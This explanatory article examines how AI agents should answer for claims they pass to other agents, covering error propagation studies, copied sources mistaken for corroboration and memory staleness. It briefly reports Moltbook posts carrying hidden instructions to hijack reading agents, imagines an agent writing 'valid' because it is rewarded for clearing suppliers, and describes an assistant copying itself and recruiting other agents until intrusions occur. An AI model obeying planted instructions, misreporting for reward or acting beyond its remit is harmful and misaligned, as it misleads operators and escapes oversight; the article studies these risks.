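# Accountability of AI agents for the information they pass to other agents

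## What it means for an AI agent to answer for what it says

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools or message other agents. Its operator is the person or company that runs it and on whose behalf it acts. Agents increasingly rely on what other agents tell them, much as people rely on scientists, journalists and colleagues for what they don't have time to check themselves. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect people to get more and more of this information through agents that in turn consult other agents. A person who passes on falsehoods can face a defamation suit, a perjury charge or a damaged reputation. Researchers and lawyers disagree about whether agents should face similar consequences, or only the people and companies behind them.

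### The lapsed certificate

Suppose a manufacturer uses AI agents to help buy parts. A research agent looks into supplier S and writes "supplier S holds a valid safety certificate" into a shared memory, a store of text or data that several agents can read and write. A summarising agent reads the entry and repeats it in a briefing. A purchasing agent reads both the entry and the briefing, then places an order. The certificate had lapsed, so the manufacturer now owns parts it cannot use. The three agents may have the same operator or different ones.

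The purchasing agent behaved much as a sensible buyer would. It looked for a certificate, found two entries that agreed and none that disagreed, and placed the order. But the briefing only restated the research agent's entry, so the agreement was worth less than it seemed, and the purchasing agent could not tell this from anything in the store. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that restates what it has read adds agreement without adding evidence.

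In this example, a rule that covers only what agents do would apply only to the purchasing agent's order, because the other two agents only wrote text. Under that rule, either nobody is at fault, because the order was reasonable given the information available, or the purchasing agent is at fault, even though it neither introduced the falsehood nor passed it on.

*Responsibility and blame*, a paper on the formal theory of causation, gives a way to put numbers on this. An agent's degree of responsibility measures how far its act caused an outcome, given the facts as they were. Its degree of blame depends on what it believed beforehand. List the situations the agent thought possible, and then:

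blame = the sum, over those situations, of (probability the agent gave the situation) × (its responsibility in that situation)

The paper's example is a marksman who does not know whether his rifle holds the live bullet. If it does, his responsibility for the death is 1, but his blame is only the probability he assigned to having the live bullet, which may be 0. The purchasing agent is in the same position. If it put the chance of a lapsed certificate at 2%, its responsibility for ordering the useless parts is 1 and its blame is 0.02.

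That figure takes the agent's beliefs as given, however, so an agent that believes whatever it reads would score just as well. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposing view that an agent downstream of outside information is responsible both for accepting it and for passing it on. On that view, neither the purchasing agent nor the summarising agent can excuse itself by blaming the research agent. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) lean the other way in *Truthful AI*, arguing that if misleading sources caused an AI system's falsehood, the system was probably not negligent and no sanction is appropriate. Much depends on how much effort a check would have taken. If the certifier keeps a public register that takes a second to search, having read the claim in the shared memory is a weak excuse for placing a large order without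 checking.

### Source, grounds and consequence

A claim is a statement that an agent passes on as true, in a message or in a stored memory. The agent does not have to believe the statement. Marchal and colleagues similarly define an epistemic AI agent by what it does (it pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input, and it shapes the information around it) and leave aside whether it can hold justified beliefs. The agent also does not need to have an audience in mind. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents that nobody had told about a partner still read a partner's intermediate result, from a store described to them as for their own convenience. The research agent may have written its line about supplier S as a note to itself.

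Information accountability means being identifiable as the source of a claim, having to give grounds for it, and bearing a consequence if it was false or careless. (The phrase has an older use in material from MIT's computer-science laboratory, CSAIL, where it refers to tracing how someone used information and whether the use was proper, which concerns privacy more than truth.) The three parts adapt a definition from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

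Bovens could take the actor's identity for granted, since a minister has a name and an office. An AI agent's identity has to be established. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties an AI system's actions to a human principal, while "thick" identity picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals. For the certificate entry, thin identity would let the manufacturer find the company that ran the research agent, and thick identity would let the manufacturer find the same agent again next month and treat that agent differently.

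Demanding grounds means that someone can ask the research agent, or its operator, what the entry was based on, and can ask further questions if the answer is poor. Publishing logs is not enough, because open records do not by themselves subject anyone to questioning by a particular forum. Bovens separates transparency from accountability for this reason.

Scholars differ on whether accountability also requires a consequence. Bovens requires only that a consequence be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. Kun (2025) applies the same scheme to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?* and says there is no accountability without a sanction. But a consequence need not be a punishment. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what agents would need to give and demand accounts among themselves, and they list four remedies: correcting the error,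 sanctioning whoever is responsible, compensating the victim, and changing procedures to prevent a recurrence. In their fictional earthquake-relief mission, a delivery robot runs into an obstacle missing from its map. The human operator questions the robot and learns that its rules let it request a new survey only when the map is at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. Instead of punishing a robot, the operator lowers the threshold to one hour.

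Even correcting the error is hard, because the briefing still carries the old version after the research agent corrects its entry. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of persistent agent memory, treats this as an open problem, since a retraction has to reach every derived copy across every agent that read the original.

### Five ways a claim can fail

On the day of the order, supplier S has no valid certificate. Whether the research agent did something wrong, and what, depends on the information it had.

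The agent may have lied if, for example, its operator rewards it for each supplier it clears and it has come to write "valid" whenever that closes the file. Evans and colleagues define a lie by an AI system as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for truth. They leave out the intention to deceive because it is unclear whether many AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and because the damage is the same with or without that intention.

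In a more ordinary case, the agent was careless and took the word "valid" from the supplier's brochure without checking the register. This is close to what Evans and colleagues call a negligent falsehood, a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. They would judge negligence by the information the agent had, what current AI can understand of the topic, and how strict the field's standards are, not by why the agent made the statement. Many lies would also count as negligent under this test, without anyone having to prove a motive.

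If the register was wrong because a clerk had not yet recorded the lapse, the research agent made an honest error. All the evidence available to it pointed to a valid certificate, and Evans and colleagues think a penalty would be unfair.

Lying is harder to tell apart from carelessness or honest error in a language model than in a person. A human researcher who cites a register page that does not exist is almost certainly lying, but a model can do so without meaning to deceive. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a proposal for governing knowledge bases that agents write together, notes that such inventions are presented in the same form and with the same confidence as real knowledge. Whether an agent was careless in citing an invented page then depends on how easily it could have checked the page.

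Information can be correct when an agent records it and stale when another agent uses it, as when a certificate in force in March lapses in May and an order relying on it goes out in June. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) defines a memory as stale when the current record on the question withdraws what the memory states. Staleness is easy to miss because the memory still links correctly to its original source. In Nakayashiki's procurement test, agents inherited six short memories and could look up the records behind two. One memory warned against a low-cost vendor with poor deliveries, but later delivery data had withdrawn the warning. When the agents chose their own checks, they followed the outdated memory in 112 of 150 runs. The figure was 114 after Nakayashiki corrected a slip in the scenario's wording. The stale warning steered agents away from a vendor that had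 improved, whereas a stale certificate steers them toward a vendor whose certification has lapsed.

An agent can also withhold something it knows. Suppose the research agent had read that the certificate would expire within days, but wrote only that it was valid. Evans and colleagues would allow this true statement under their narrow standard, which forbids falsehoods and almost always leaves an AI system free to say nothing. They also describe a broader ideal that rules out misleading with true statements, but regard it as too vague to enforce precisely. Requiring agents to volunteer bad news would therefore take a separate duty to disclose.

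### Provenance, bonds and reputation

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what its author derived it from, such as a link to the register page and the date the agent read it. It lets a reader look for the grounds without asking the author, though the reader may still not look.

A bond is money or another asset that someone deposits in advance and loses, in whole or in part, if an adjudicator, which may be a person or a system, finds their claim false. Blockchain writers call the deposit a stake, and slashing is the loss of some or all of it under a rule the parties set beforehand. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a version that covers an agent's conduct. The company that provides the agent registers a promise, such as that the agent will email only one address, and deposits collateral behind it. A user who suspects a breach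 files a challenge, posts their own bond, and is paid from the collateral if the breach is proven. Checking a promise that the certificate is valid would require someone to look at evidence outside the agent's logs.

Reputation is a public record of past conduct that others use to decide whom to believe or hire. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model it as a kind of capital, in that a long, good record brings in business and misconduct puts future business at risk. This threat weakens if the offender can easily start again under a new name, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes persistent identity a condition of any reputation mechanism for agents.

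### How agents differ from human sources

These devices come from dealings among people and firms, and agents depart from that model in several ways.

AI agents can multiply and disappear. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Months later, the FBI calls about intrusions into a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit responsibility for the one that approved the routing.

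Many AI agents keep no memory from one interaction to the next, so an agent that a platform penalised yesterday can return today without remembering the penalty. Johnson concludes that sanctions have to work as access controls, which the system enforces whether or not the agent has learned anything. Fining the operator avoids this problem because the operator remembers the fine.

Several agents may also run on the same underlying model. Their judgements are then correlated, so three agents vouching for supplier S may provide little more evidence than one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed group discussions and found that teams built on a single model had fewer communication breakdowns than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from errors. The paper interprets this as a sign that such teams coordinate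 easily but share blind spots.

AI agents own nothing unless someone funds them. A damages award against the research agent would therefore collect nothing, and any money at risk would be someone else's. Arbel and colleagues propose to change this with the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that an A-corp would hold assets in its own name, which courts could reach.

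### Five positions

Proposals for dealing with false claims between agents fall into five broad positions, and many people would combine them.

- Agents should owe duties as speakers, so that an agent that passes on a claim must be ready to give its source and grounds, correct its mistakes, and lose privileges if it fails.
- Only people and companies should answer, because they control the agents, hold the money and are the ones a penalty can hurt.
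- Whoever relies on a claim should check the claim itself, against a register or other evidence, and give little weight to who made it.
- Those who make claims should put up bonds, so that a false claim costs them money.
- Agents should carry public records of past accuracy, so that unreliable ones lose readers and work.

The disagreement is largely about whether penalties change what language models say. A fine might change an agent's next claim directly, change it only by leading an operator to retrain or replace the agent, or have almost no effect. If penalties work only through the operator, the case for penalising agents themselves looks weak.

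Accountability also depends on whether anyone can establish, with reasonable effort, that a claim was false and who in the chain was at fault. The claim about the certificate is easy to check because there is a register and an expiry date. If the research agent had written "supplier S is reliable" instead, an adjudicator would have far less evidence to work with, and so would a purchasing agent that wanted to check for itself.

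## How errors spread through messages and shared memories

The false entry about supplier S misled one purchasing agent. If ten agents read the same shared memory, the entry might mislead all of them or none, depending on whose output each agent reads and what it does with a false input. Researchers have started to measure both factors, usually by planting an error in a group of agents and tracking it. Their results matter to every position on accountability because they show how much harm one false claim can do and how hard it is to trace afterwards.

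### Following one error through a group of agents

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), which uses measurements of individual agents to predict how strongly the whole group will react to an error.

Yu and colleagues run the same agents on the same question twice. They keep one run unchanged as a reference and change something in the other, such as a date in a source document. Another language model compares the two runs at every agent's input and output. It gives the difference a score from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: wrong facts, invented content, departures from the source, and irrelevance to the task.

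From many such pairs they estimate two maps for each agent. The input-assembly map, A, converts the errors in everything sent to the agent (documents and other agents' messages) into the error in its combined input. The agent-response map, M, converts the error in that input into the error in what the agent writes:

error in input = A × errors arriving

error in output = M × error in input

Separating A from M distinguishes an agent that receives a lot of bad material from one that handles bad material poorly. An agent that checks the register before it writes anything would have low values in M, however bad its inputs were. A and M are matrices (tables of numbers) because one kind of error can turn into another. For example, an invented register page in the input can become a wrong date in the output.

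The next step is to join the agents up. For each link, multiplying the reader's M by the part of its A that concerns the writer gives the effect of an error in the writer's output on the reader's output. The matrix W holds these effects for all the links. W² then covers routes of two links, W³ covers routes of three, and so on. Adding them gives the error in every agent's output:

errors in outputs = (I + W + W² + … + W^L) × M × B × z

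Here z is the original error, B records which agents receive it directly, and L is the number of links in the longest route. The identity matrix I covers the agents that receive the error directly. The sum is finite because REPA treats each turn in a back-and-forth between two agents as a new step.

### Two routes for the same error

An example with one number per agent shows the effect of the sum. It adds a second summarising agent to the certificate example, and the purchasing agent reads only the two summarising agents' briefings.

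An error of size 1 enters the research agent, which passes on 0.9 of it. Each summarising agent reads that entry and passes on 0.8 of the error, so each briefing carries 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The purchasing agent gives each briefing a weight of 0.6 and passes on 0.9 of the total:

0.9 × (0.6 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.72) = 0.78

If it had read only one briefing, the result would have been 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.39.

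Every agent here passes on less error than it takes in. The final error still doubles, because the same mistake arrives by two routes and the purchasing agent adds them together. If it knew that both briefings came from one entry, it could halve the weight on each and get back to 0.39. (These numbers measure how far an output has changed. They are not the probability of a bad order.)

### How well REPA predicts, and where errors do most damage

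Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three open Qwen models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. They arranged the agents in six workflows: a sequence, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop, and a mesh with many cross-connections. They also built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, with 1,500 questions in ten settings. Seven of the settings are subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and three are existing question sets that require combining several documents. Most of the main experiments use HotpotQA, one of those three sets.

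REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured reactions, ranging from 0.50 to 0.93 across the ten settings. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering from least to most affected. Direct regression, which fits a single formula from the original error to the final output and ignores the route between them, reached 0.47. But REPA was hardly better at predicting the size of a reaction, with an average error of about 0.23 against 0.25 for direct regression. So REPA can help an operator choose the less fragile of two arrangements, but it is a poor guide to how much damage to expect. One weakness in the scoring was that the researchers told the model comparing the runs which error they had planted, and instructed it to ignore that information.

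The effect on accuracy depended heavily on where the error entered. When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into the input that all the agents shared, average accuracy across the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Part of this gap is expected because more agents received the shared error. A shared memory is also a shared input, so a false entry there is likely to resemble the more damaging case.

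The loss of accuracy also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the 14-billion-parameter model, an error in the shared input cut accuracy from 0.38 to 0.08 in the mesh, but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in the feedback loop. The largest model was the most accurate on clean questions, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the input contained an error.

REPA can also work backward to look for the agent at fault. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent by telling it to return a placeholder instead of an answer. REPA measures how much each agent's work declined, subtracts the part that declines earlier in the chain would explain, and picks the agent with the largest remainder. It found the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose work had changed most, and its false-positive rate was 5%, down from 23%. This is promising for anyone who has to divide blame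 along a chain, but the test was fairly easy because a placeholder is more conspicuous than a plausible falsehood. The method also needs a run without the fault for comparison, which an investigator may not have.

In a related test, they disabled selected agents and then restored only one agent's original instructions. Choosing that agent with REPA raised accuracy from about 0.17 to 0.31, close to the 0.32 of a group with no disabled agents.

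They also used REPA to decide where to add evidence. A search tool retrieved passages relevant to the question, and the researchers gave them to no agent, to the agents at the start, to every agent, or only to the agent that REPA identified as the best place to intervene. Compared with giving no evidence, the last option raised accuracy by 19 points on average and used 16% more tokens, the units of text that models process. Most of that gain may come from having evidence at all, since the questions contained no planted errors and the researchers did not test a randomly chosen agent for comparison. Careful placement has better support from another comparison, in which giving the passages to REPA's chosen agent worked better than giving them to the starting agents on all three models and used fewer tokens. Giving them to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to the chosen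 agent. It was 2 points more accurate on one model, ahead by more than that on the 14-billion-parameter model, and 4 points less accurate on the third.

### Why a copy looks like corroboration

The doubling in the worked example comes from mistakenly treating two copies as two pieces of evidence. Suppose a "valid" entry is four times as likely when the certificate is valid as when it has lapsed, and the purchasing agent starts at even odds. One entry moves the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second report of the same quality, from an agent that checked for itself, would move them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But a summarising agent that copies the entry will write "valid" whether or not the certificate has lapsed, so its briefing should leave the odds at 4 to 1. If the purchasing agent cannot see that the briefing was copied, it will count it as a second independent report and end up at 94%.

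Many reports fall between a pure copy and an independent check. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for this, which holds when the sources' errors follow a normal distribution with equal spread. If k sources have errors with correlation ρ, together they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. Three sources with a correlation of 0 are worth three, and three perfect copies are worth one. At a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5, and no number of them is ever worth more than two.

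Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how much more often language models accept a claim when it is repeated. They wrote false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge to draw on, and presented each claim in reports from invented news outlets. With one report, the small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims. With three identical reports from three outlets, it accepted 71%. The figures for phi4, a somewhat larger model, were 21% and 90%. True claims about invented people gained acceptance at nearly the same rates, so repetition made the models more likely to accept claims but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

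The names on the reports also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the falsehoods and phi4 accepted 62%. Three agents with different names could therefore be more persuasive than one agent repeating itself, even if they all copied the same entry. That may not hold for every model, since *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that repeated assertions can put as much pressure on a model as several distinct speakers.

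Some models accept fewer falsehoods when told that the reports they read are copies. Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted 76% of the falsehoods from three copies without the note and accepted none with it, while the two small models barely changed. All the models tested are small or older, and the difference between them suggests that newer ones may do better. But even Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every falsehood when the three reports were worded differently and had no note, and 36% when a note said they were rewrites of one story.

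Summarising agents reword their sources, which hides copies from software that looks for overlapping text. One such detector linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten.

Adding a reviewer may not help either. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents drew conclusions from the same feed. Acceptance of a rumour was above 50% both when the group decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the conclusions. Knowing that sources share an origin is not always enough. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims could recognise that several papers came from one clinical trial and still gave those papers too much combined weight.

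Telling agents to count each source only once can prevent some errors but cause others. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction in simple puzzles where the correct probability was known. Two sources each produced three reports, and the researchers varied how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. When those reports erred independently, the instruction made two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, less accurate because they followed it and discarded good evidence. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with independent reports, but the instruction helped it when the reports were exact copies. An agent therefore needs to know how its sources are related rather than treat them all with suspicion.

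Agents with the same blind spots can also agree on a mistake without copying one another. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) considers the extreme case in which all the agents perceive the facts through the same internal representation. It proves that adding more agents then never removes the remaining error, and that no one can tell from their answers whether a consensus is correct.

### Whether errors grow or fade

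Adding agents to a chain can reduce unsupported content without making answers more accurate. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 experiments in which each agent in a chain received the original question and everything that earlier agents had written, then produced a revised answer. In chains of three, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

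Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, reached a gloomier result by following one planted falsehood. They count an agent as having adopted the falsehood if its output states it or depends on it, and they leave out cases where the agent mentions the claim only to reject it. In their model, an agent's chance of holding the falsehood in the next round is

(1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × [1 − product of (1 − β × s_j) over the agents it reads]

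where s is the agent's current chance of holding it, s_j is the same figure for each agent j that it reads, β is the chance that one such agent passes it on in a round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. The group reaches a false consensus when the average chance rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds.

Xie and colleagues fitted this formula to experiments and found that δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never abandoned the falsehood once they had adopted it. By the end, between 82% and 100% of agents held it, depending on the layout. The mesh had the lowest β, at 0.37, but still ended at 98% because an agent's chance of adopting the falsehood rises with the number of believers it reads. Reading one believer gives it a 37% chance in that round, and reading five raises the chance to 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%.

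The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Jamshidi and colleagues scored whole answers, which later agents can improve by removing unsupported statements, while Xie and colleagues tracked a single claim that agents had little reason to doubt. The claim "Supplier S holds a valid safety certificate" is much closer to the second case because it is short, plausible and useful to whoever reads it next.

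### Errors that stay in memory

A false memory can do harm for longer than a false message because it remains after the conversation ends and can affect the next task. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers distorted records in the memory of a Qwen-based agent. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions remained, and 97% of the agent's wrong answers cited the distorted record. Having other evidence helped most. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer.

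Out-of-date memories can be just as harmful, as Nakayashiki's vendor test showed, and experience can make it worse. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents a task that relied on a lesson from earlier tasks of the same kind. They succeeded 97 to 100% of the time when the lesson still held, but when it was out of date, their success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. A research agent that has cleared supplier S ten times may therefore be less likely to notice that the certificate has lapsed than one that has cleared it once.

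Deleting the corrupted record only partly solves the problem. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents with a correct record, a corrupted one and none, keeping everything else the same. Removing the corrupted record reduced the harm, but agents then lacked information they needed and did much worse than those with the correct record.

By that time the error may also have produced new records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects later behaviour from one that an agent writes back into memory in a new form. In the certificate example, the bad order is an effect on behaviour. If the purchasing agent then notes "bought from S, certificate in order", it writes the error back into memory under a different author and a later date. A later correction may never reach that note. *Always-On Agents* describes a benchmark in which memory systems scored 3% and 1% on two tasks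 that test whether a change to one entry reaches the entries that depend on it.

In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) studied whether one agent's bias can reach another through stored records. A first agent wrote four answers to each of a set of questions, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which to keep. A second agent then worked with those records in its memory. Liu measured the distance between the scores for its answers and the scores for those of an agent using unbiased records, where 0 means no difference. On an older DeepSeek chat model the distance was 13.18, even though the biased records averaged only 298 words and the unbiased ones 290. When a language model summarised the records before storing them, the distance fell to 2.03. Liu also mixed biased and unbiased records, and saw an effect when only 20% were biased, the lowest share tested.

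The newer DeepSeek V4-Pro did not show this contagion, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran the Claude test only once. A bias towards citing authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract gives a high figure for authority bias, but it comes from a single early run that Liu could not reproduce. The experiment concerns the style of answers, not their truth, so it is weak evidence that false claims spread in the same way. The tests with distorted and outdated records are better evidence on that question.

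### Planted posts on Moltbook

Some people put harmful text in front of agents on purpose. Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and reply to each other, opened in January 2026. MacCleery (2026), in *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, reports that security researchers found about 500 posts there with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agents that read them. Some were designed to stay in an agent's memory and take effect later, which made them hard to stop or trace. Hidden instructions are different from false claims, but they can reach an agent the same way.

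Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, help explain why that route works. They analysed 361,605 Moltbook posts and 2.8 million comments, and inspected the software that most of the agents ran on. What an agent wrote depended largely on the text it was given at that moment, including its identity file, stored memory and material from the platform. Anyone who can get text into an agent's memory can therefore influence what it writes long after the original post has disappeared from view.

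Moltbook also shows that a large number of agents can belong to far fewer people. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents within days, but MacCleery cites a review that found only about 17,000 human owners, an average of nearly 90 agents each. Dozens of agents that agree with each other on the site could all belong to one person.

### Invented sources that come to look real

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from several language models against real records to see how often the models invented sources. The match rate was 16.5% for references that a single model had produced and 87.4% for references that two models had produced for the same prompt. In this study, agreement was evidence that a reference was real because the models wrote their answers separately, and two models are unlikely to invent the same reference by chance.

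That protection disappears once agents read each other's work. Suppose the research agent writes that the certificate is valid "according to register entry 4471", and no such entry exists. The summarising agent copies the number into its briefing, and another agent copies it from the briefing into the supplier's file. An agent that later searches the shared memory for entry 4471 will find three documents that mention it, so the citation looks well established even though all three mentions come from the same error.

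If the later documents keep the conclusion but drop the reference, the error becomes even harder to undo because there is no source to check. *Always-On Agents* describes a study in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source did worse than an empty memory, because the agent remained confident and could not correct itself. Saving the source before the conclusion fixed the problem, and memory systems that limit the spread of errors often start from the same idea.

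## The case for holding agents to the claims they make

Storing a source with every claim helps only if someone makes sure the source is sound and acts when it turns out not to be. The first of the five positions gives that responsibility to the agent that made the claim. On this view, when the research agent writes that supplier S holds a valid certificate, it takes on four duties: to have grounds for the claim, to give them when asked, to withdraw the claim if it turns out to be wrong, and to tell the agents that relied on it. The idea comes from a long-running debate in philosophy about what speakers owe their listeners.

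### What a speaker takes on

In his 1946 essay "Other Minds", J. L. Austin compared telling people things to making promises. Someone who hears "I know" may rely on the claim and repeat it, so Austin wrote that "if I say it lightly, I may be responsible for getting you into trouble." Later philosophers explained this responsibility in different ways.

In "Knowing and Asserting" (1996), Timothy Williamson defended the knowledge norm, under which a speaker should assert something only if they know it. A blog essay from Oxford University Press (2015) gives a looser version that requires only relevant evidence. The two rules treat honest errors differently. If the register was wrong and the certificate was invalid, the research agent didn't know that it was valid, so it broke the knowledge norm even though it wasn't careless. It still followed the looser rule, because the register was relevant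 evidence. A scheme based on the knowledge norm would record a fault for every false claim and then need a second rule to excuse the blameless ones.

Other arguments start from what the listener receives. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) argues that telling someone something gives them a reason to believe it that does not come from evidence about the speaker. Suppose a woman tells a man that it is noon and he ignores her. She can fairly feel slighted, unless he only doubts her watch. He would not have slighted her if he had overheard her telling someone else. If he trusts her and someone later challenges him about the time, he is entitled to demand a reason from her, and to complain that she misled him if she has none. *Getting told and being believed* (Moran 2005) similarly describes the speaker as assuming responsibility for the truth of the statement, which makes it a reason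 to believe.

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) extends the obligation to assertions in general, so whoever asserts a claim must be able to show that they were entitled to make it. Agents can divide this labour. If the manufacturer's finance department asks why the purchasing agent trusted supplier S, the purchasing agent can refer the question to the research agent instead of repeating the search, as long as the research agent can answer it.

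### Messages, notes and quotations

In Hinchman's account, a speaker is accountable to the person they tell. A message to the purchasing agent has an addressee, but an entry in a shared memory may not. If the research agent wrote the line about supplier S as a note to itself, then on this account the purchasing agent was in effect eavesdropping and has no right to complain. The account would therefore exempt many of the most damaging claims from accountability.

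An operator could fix this with a rule that every entry counts as addressed to everyone who can read it, but agents would then have nowhere to record guesses. A gentler solution is to label entries. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a scheme with separate groups for beliefs, knowledge and conjectures, and a "verbatim" group for statements recorded without endorsement. Commitments pass from one group to another only if someone specifies it. The summarising agent could file its line about the certificate as verbatim and answer only for copying it accurately. The purchasing agent would then see that only one agent had vouched for the certificate. A cautious agent might label everything verbatim to avoid blame, but its readers would soon learn that its entries added nothing.

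### Duties that come from dependence

Marchal and colleagues also connect trust with duties, but they start from people's dependence on experts. They conclude that anyone who invites trust, or whom others depend on for knowledge, should be honest and conscientious as well as competent. The agent that wrote the note in the shared memory would have these duties even if it never invited trust, because other agents depend on the note.

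This argument fits the paper's definition of an epistemic agent, which is based on what the agent does. The definition covers changing one's own beliefs and changing what others know, for example by adding to a shared body of knowledge, so the research agent qualifies once other agents read its entry. The paper sets three requirements for such agents.

- Competence includes keeping up as facts change and judging how far to trust other agents. Marchal and colleagues point out that current tests mostly check whether a claim traces back to a source, which a claim copied from a bad source would pass.
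- Falsifiability means stating claims in a way that lets others show they are wrong. On request, an agent should explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it vetted its sources, and what would overturn the conclusion. For the certificate, it might give the register page, the date it read the page, and the expiry date.
- Epistemically virtuous behaviour means being truthful, admitting the limits of one's knowledge, and revising beliefs when the evidence changes.

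Falsifiability is the hardest to achieve because a model's account of its own reasoning may be a plausible story composed afterwards. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that research into models' internal workings will help. This problem matters less for a claim like the one about the certificate, because anyone can check the register page without knowing how the model reasoned.

### What counts as having grounds

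Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe the support for a claim as the observations behind it plus the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. Under their strict test, a further step strengthens the claim only if it adds a new observation or an independently validated rule. A database query can supply an observation, and sorting or filtering can preserve one, but a language model only generates more statements. "Semantic laundering" occurs when a system treats a generated statement as an observation because it arrived through a trusted channel. The summarising agent's briefing adds neither an observation nor a validated rule, so it should not strengthen the claim.

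Romanchuk and Bondar would rate anything a language model generates as weak, however good the model, which seems too strict. If the research agent actually read the register, its report carries evidence even though a language model wrote it. Hinchman's view, applied to agents, would be too generous, because it would count an agent's assertion alone as a reason to believe it. A sensible middle position is to give the report the weight of the observation it cites, reduced to allow for the chance that the agent misread or invented it.

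Kim (2026), in *Epistemic Architecture of Accountable Artificial Agents*, tries to build the duty to have grounds into the software. Kim's agent may accept information by three routes: a tool's observation, an authorised human's judgement, or a document that has passed a relevance test. A "Grounding Principle" fixes the evidence at the start of each turn, which is meant to prevent circular reasoning. Each route has three stages, called Horizon, Warrant and Commitment. *Pool-Gated Retrieval* (2026) shows how these stages work for documents.

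1. At the Horizon stage, the system collects up to 20 documents that are even loosely similar to the question.
2. At the Warrant stage, a language model checks whether each document concerns the right subject and the right fact. A brochure about supplier S's products would not pass as evidence about its certificate. If nothing passes, the model records a "knowledge gap".
3. At the Commitment stage, the system stores the approved documents and the gaps, and a model writes the answer from these alone. It must mention any gap.

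*Evidence-Obligation Pool-Gated Retrieval* (2026) tested its system on six invented documents about two colleges, with graduate employment figures for only one. Asked to compare the two, the system gave the figure it had and reported that the other was missing. An ordinary retrieval system did the same and invented nothing, so the test showed no gain in accuracy. The new system's advantage was that it recorded what it had searched for, accepted and failed to find. A single question is weak evidence, and the rule against using outside knowledge is only an instruction to the model. The paper also acknowledges that a stable version running over several cycles had "remained elusive".

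Recording missing information still seems worthwhile. The research agent could have warned the purchasing agent by writing "I found a certificate number but no expiry date," which is a claim it can defend.

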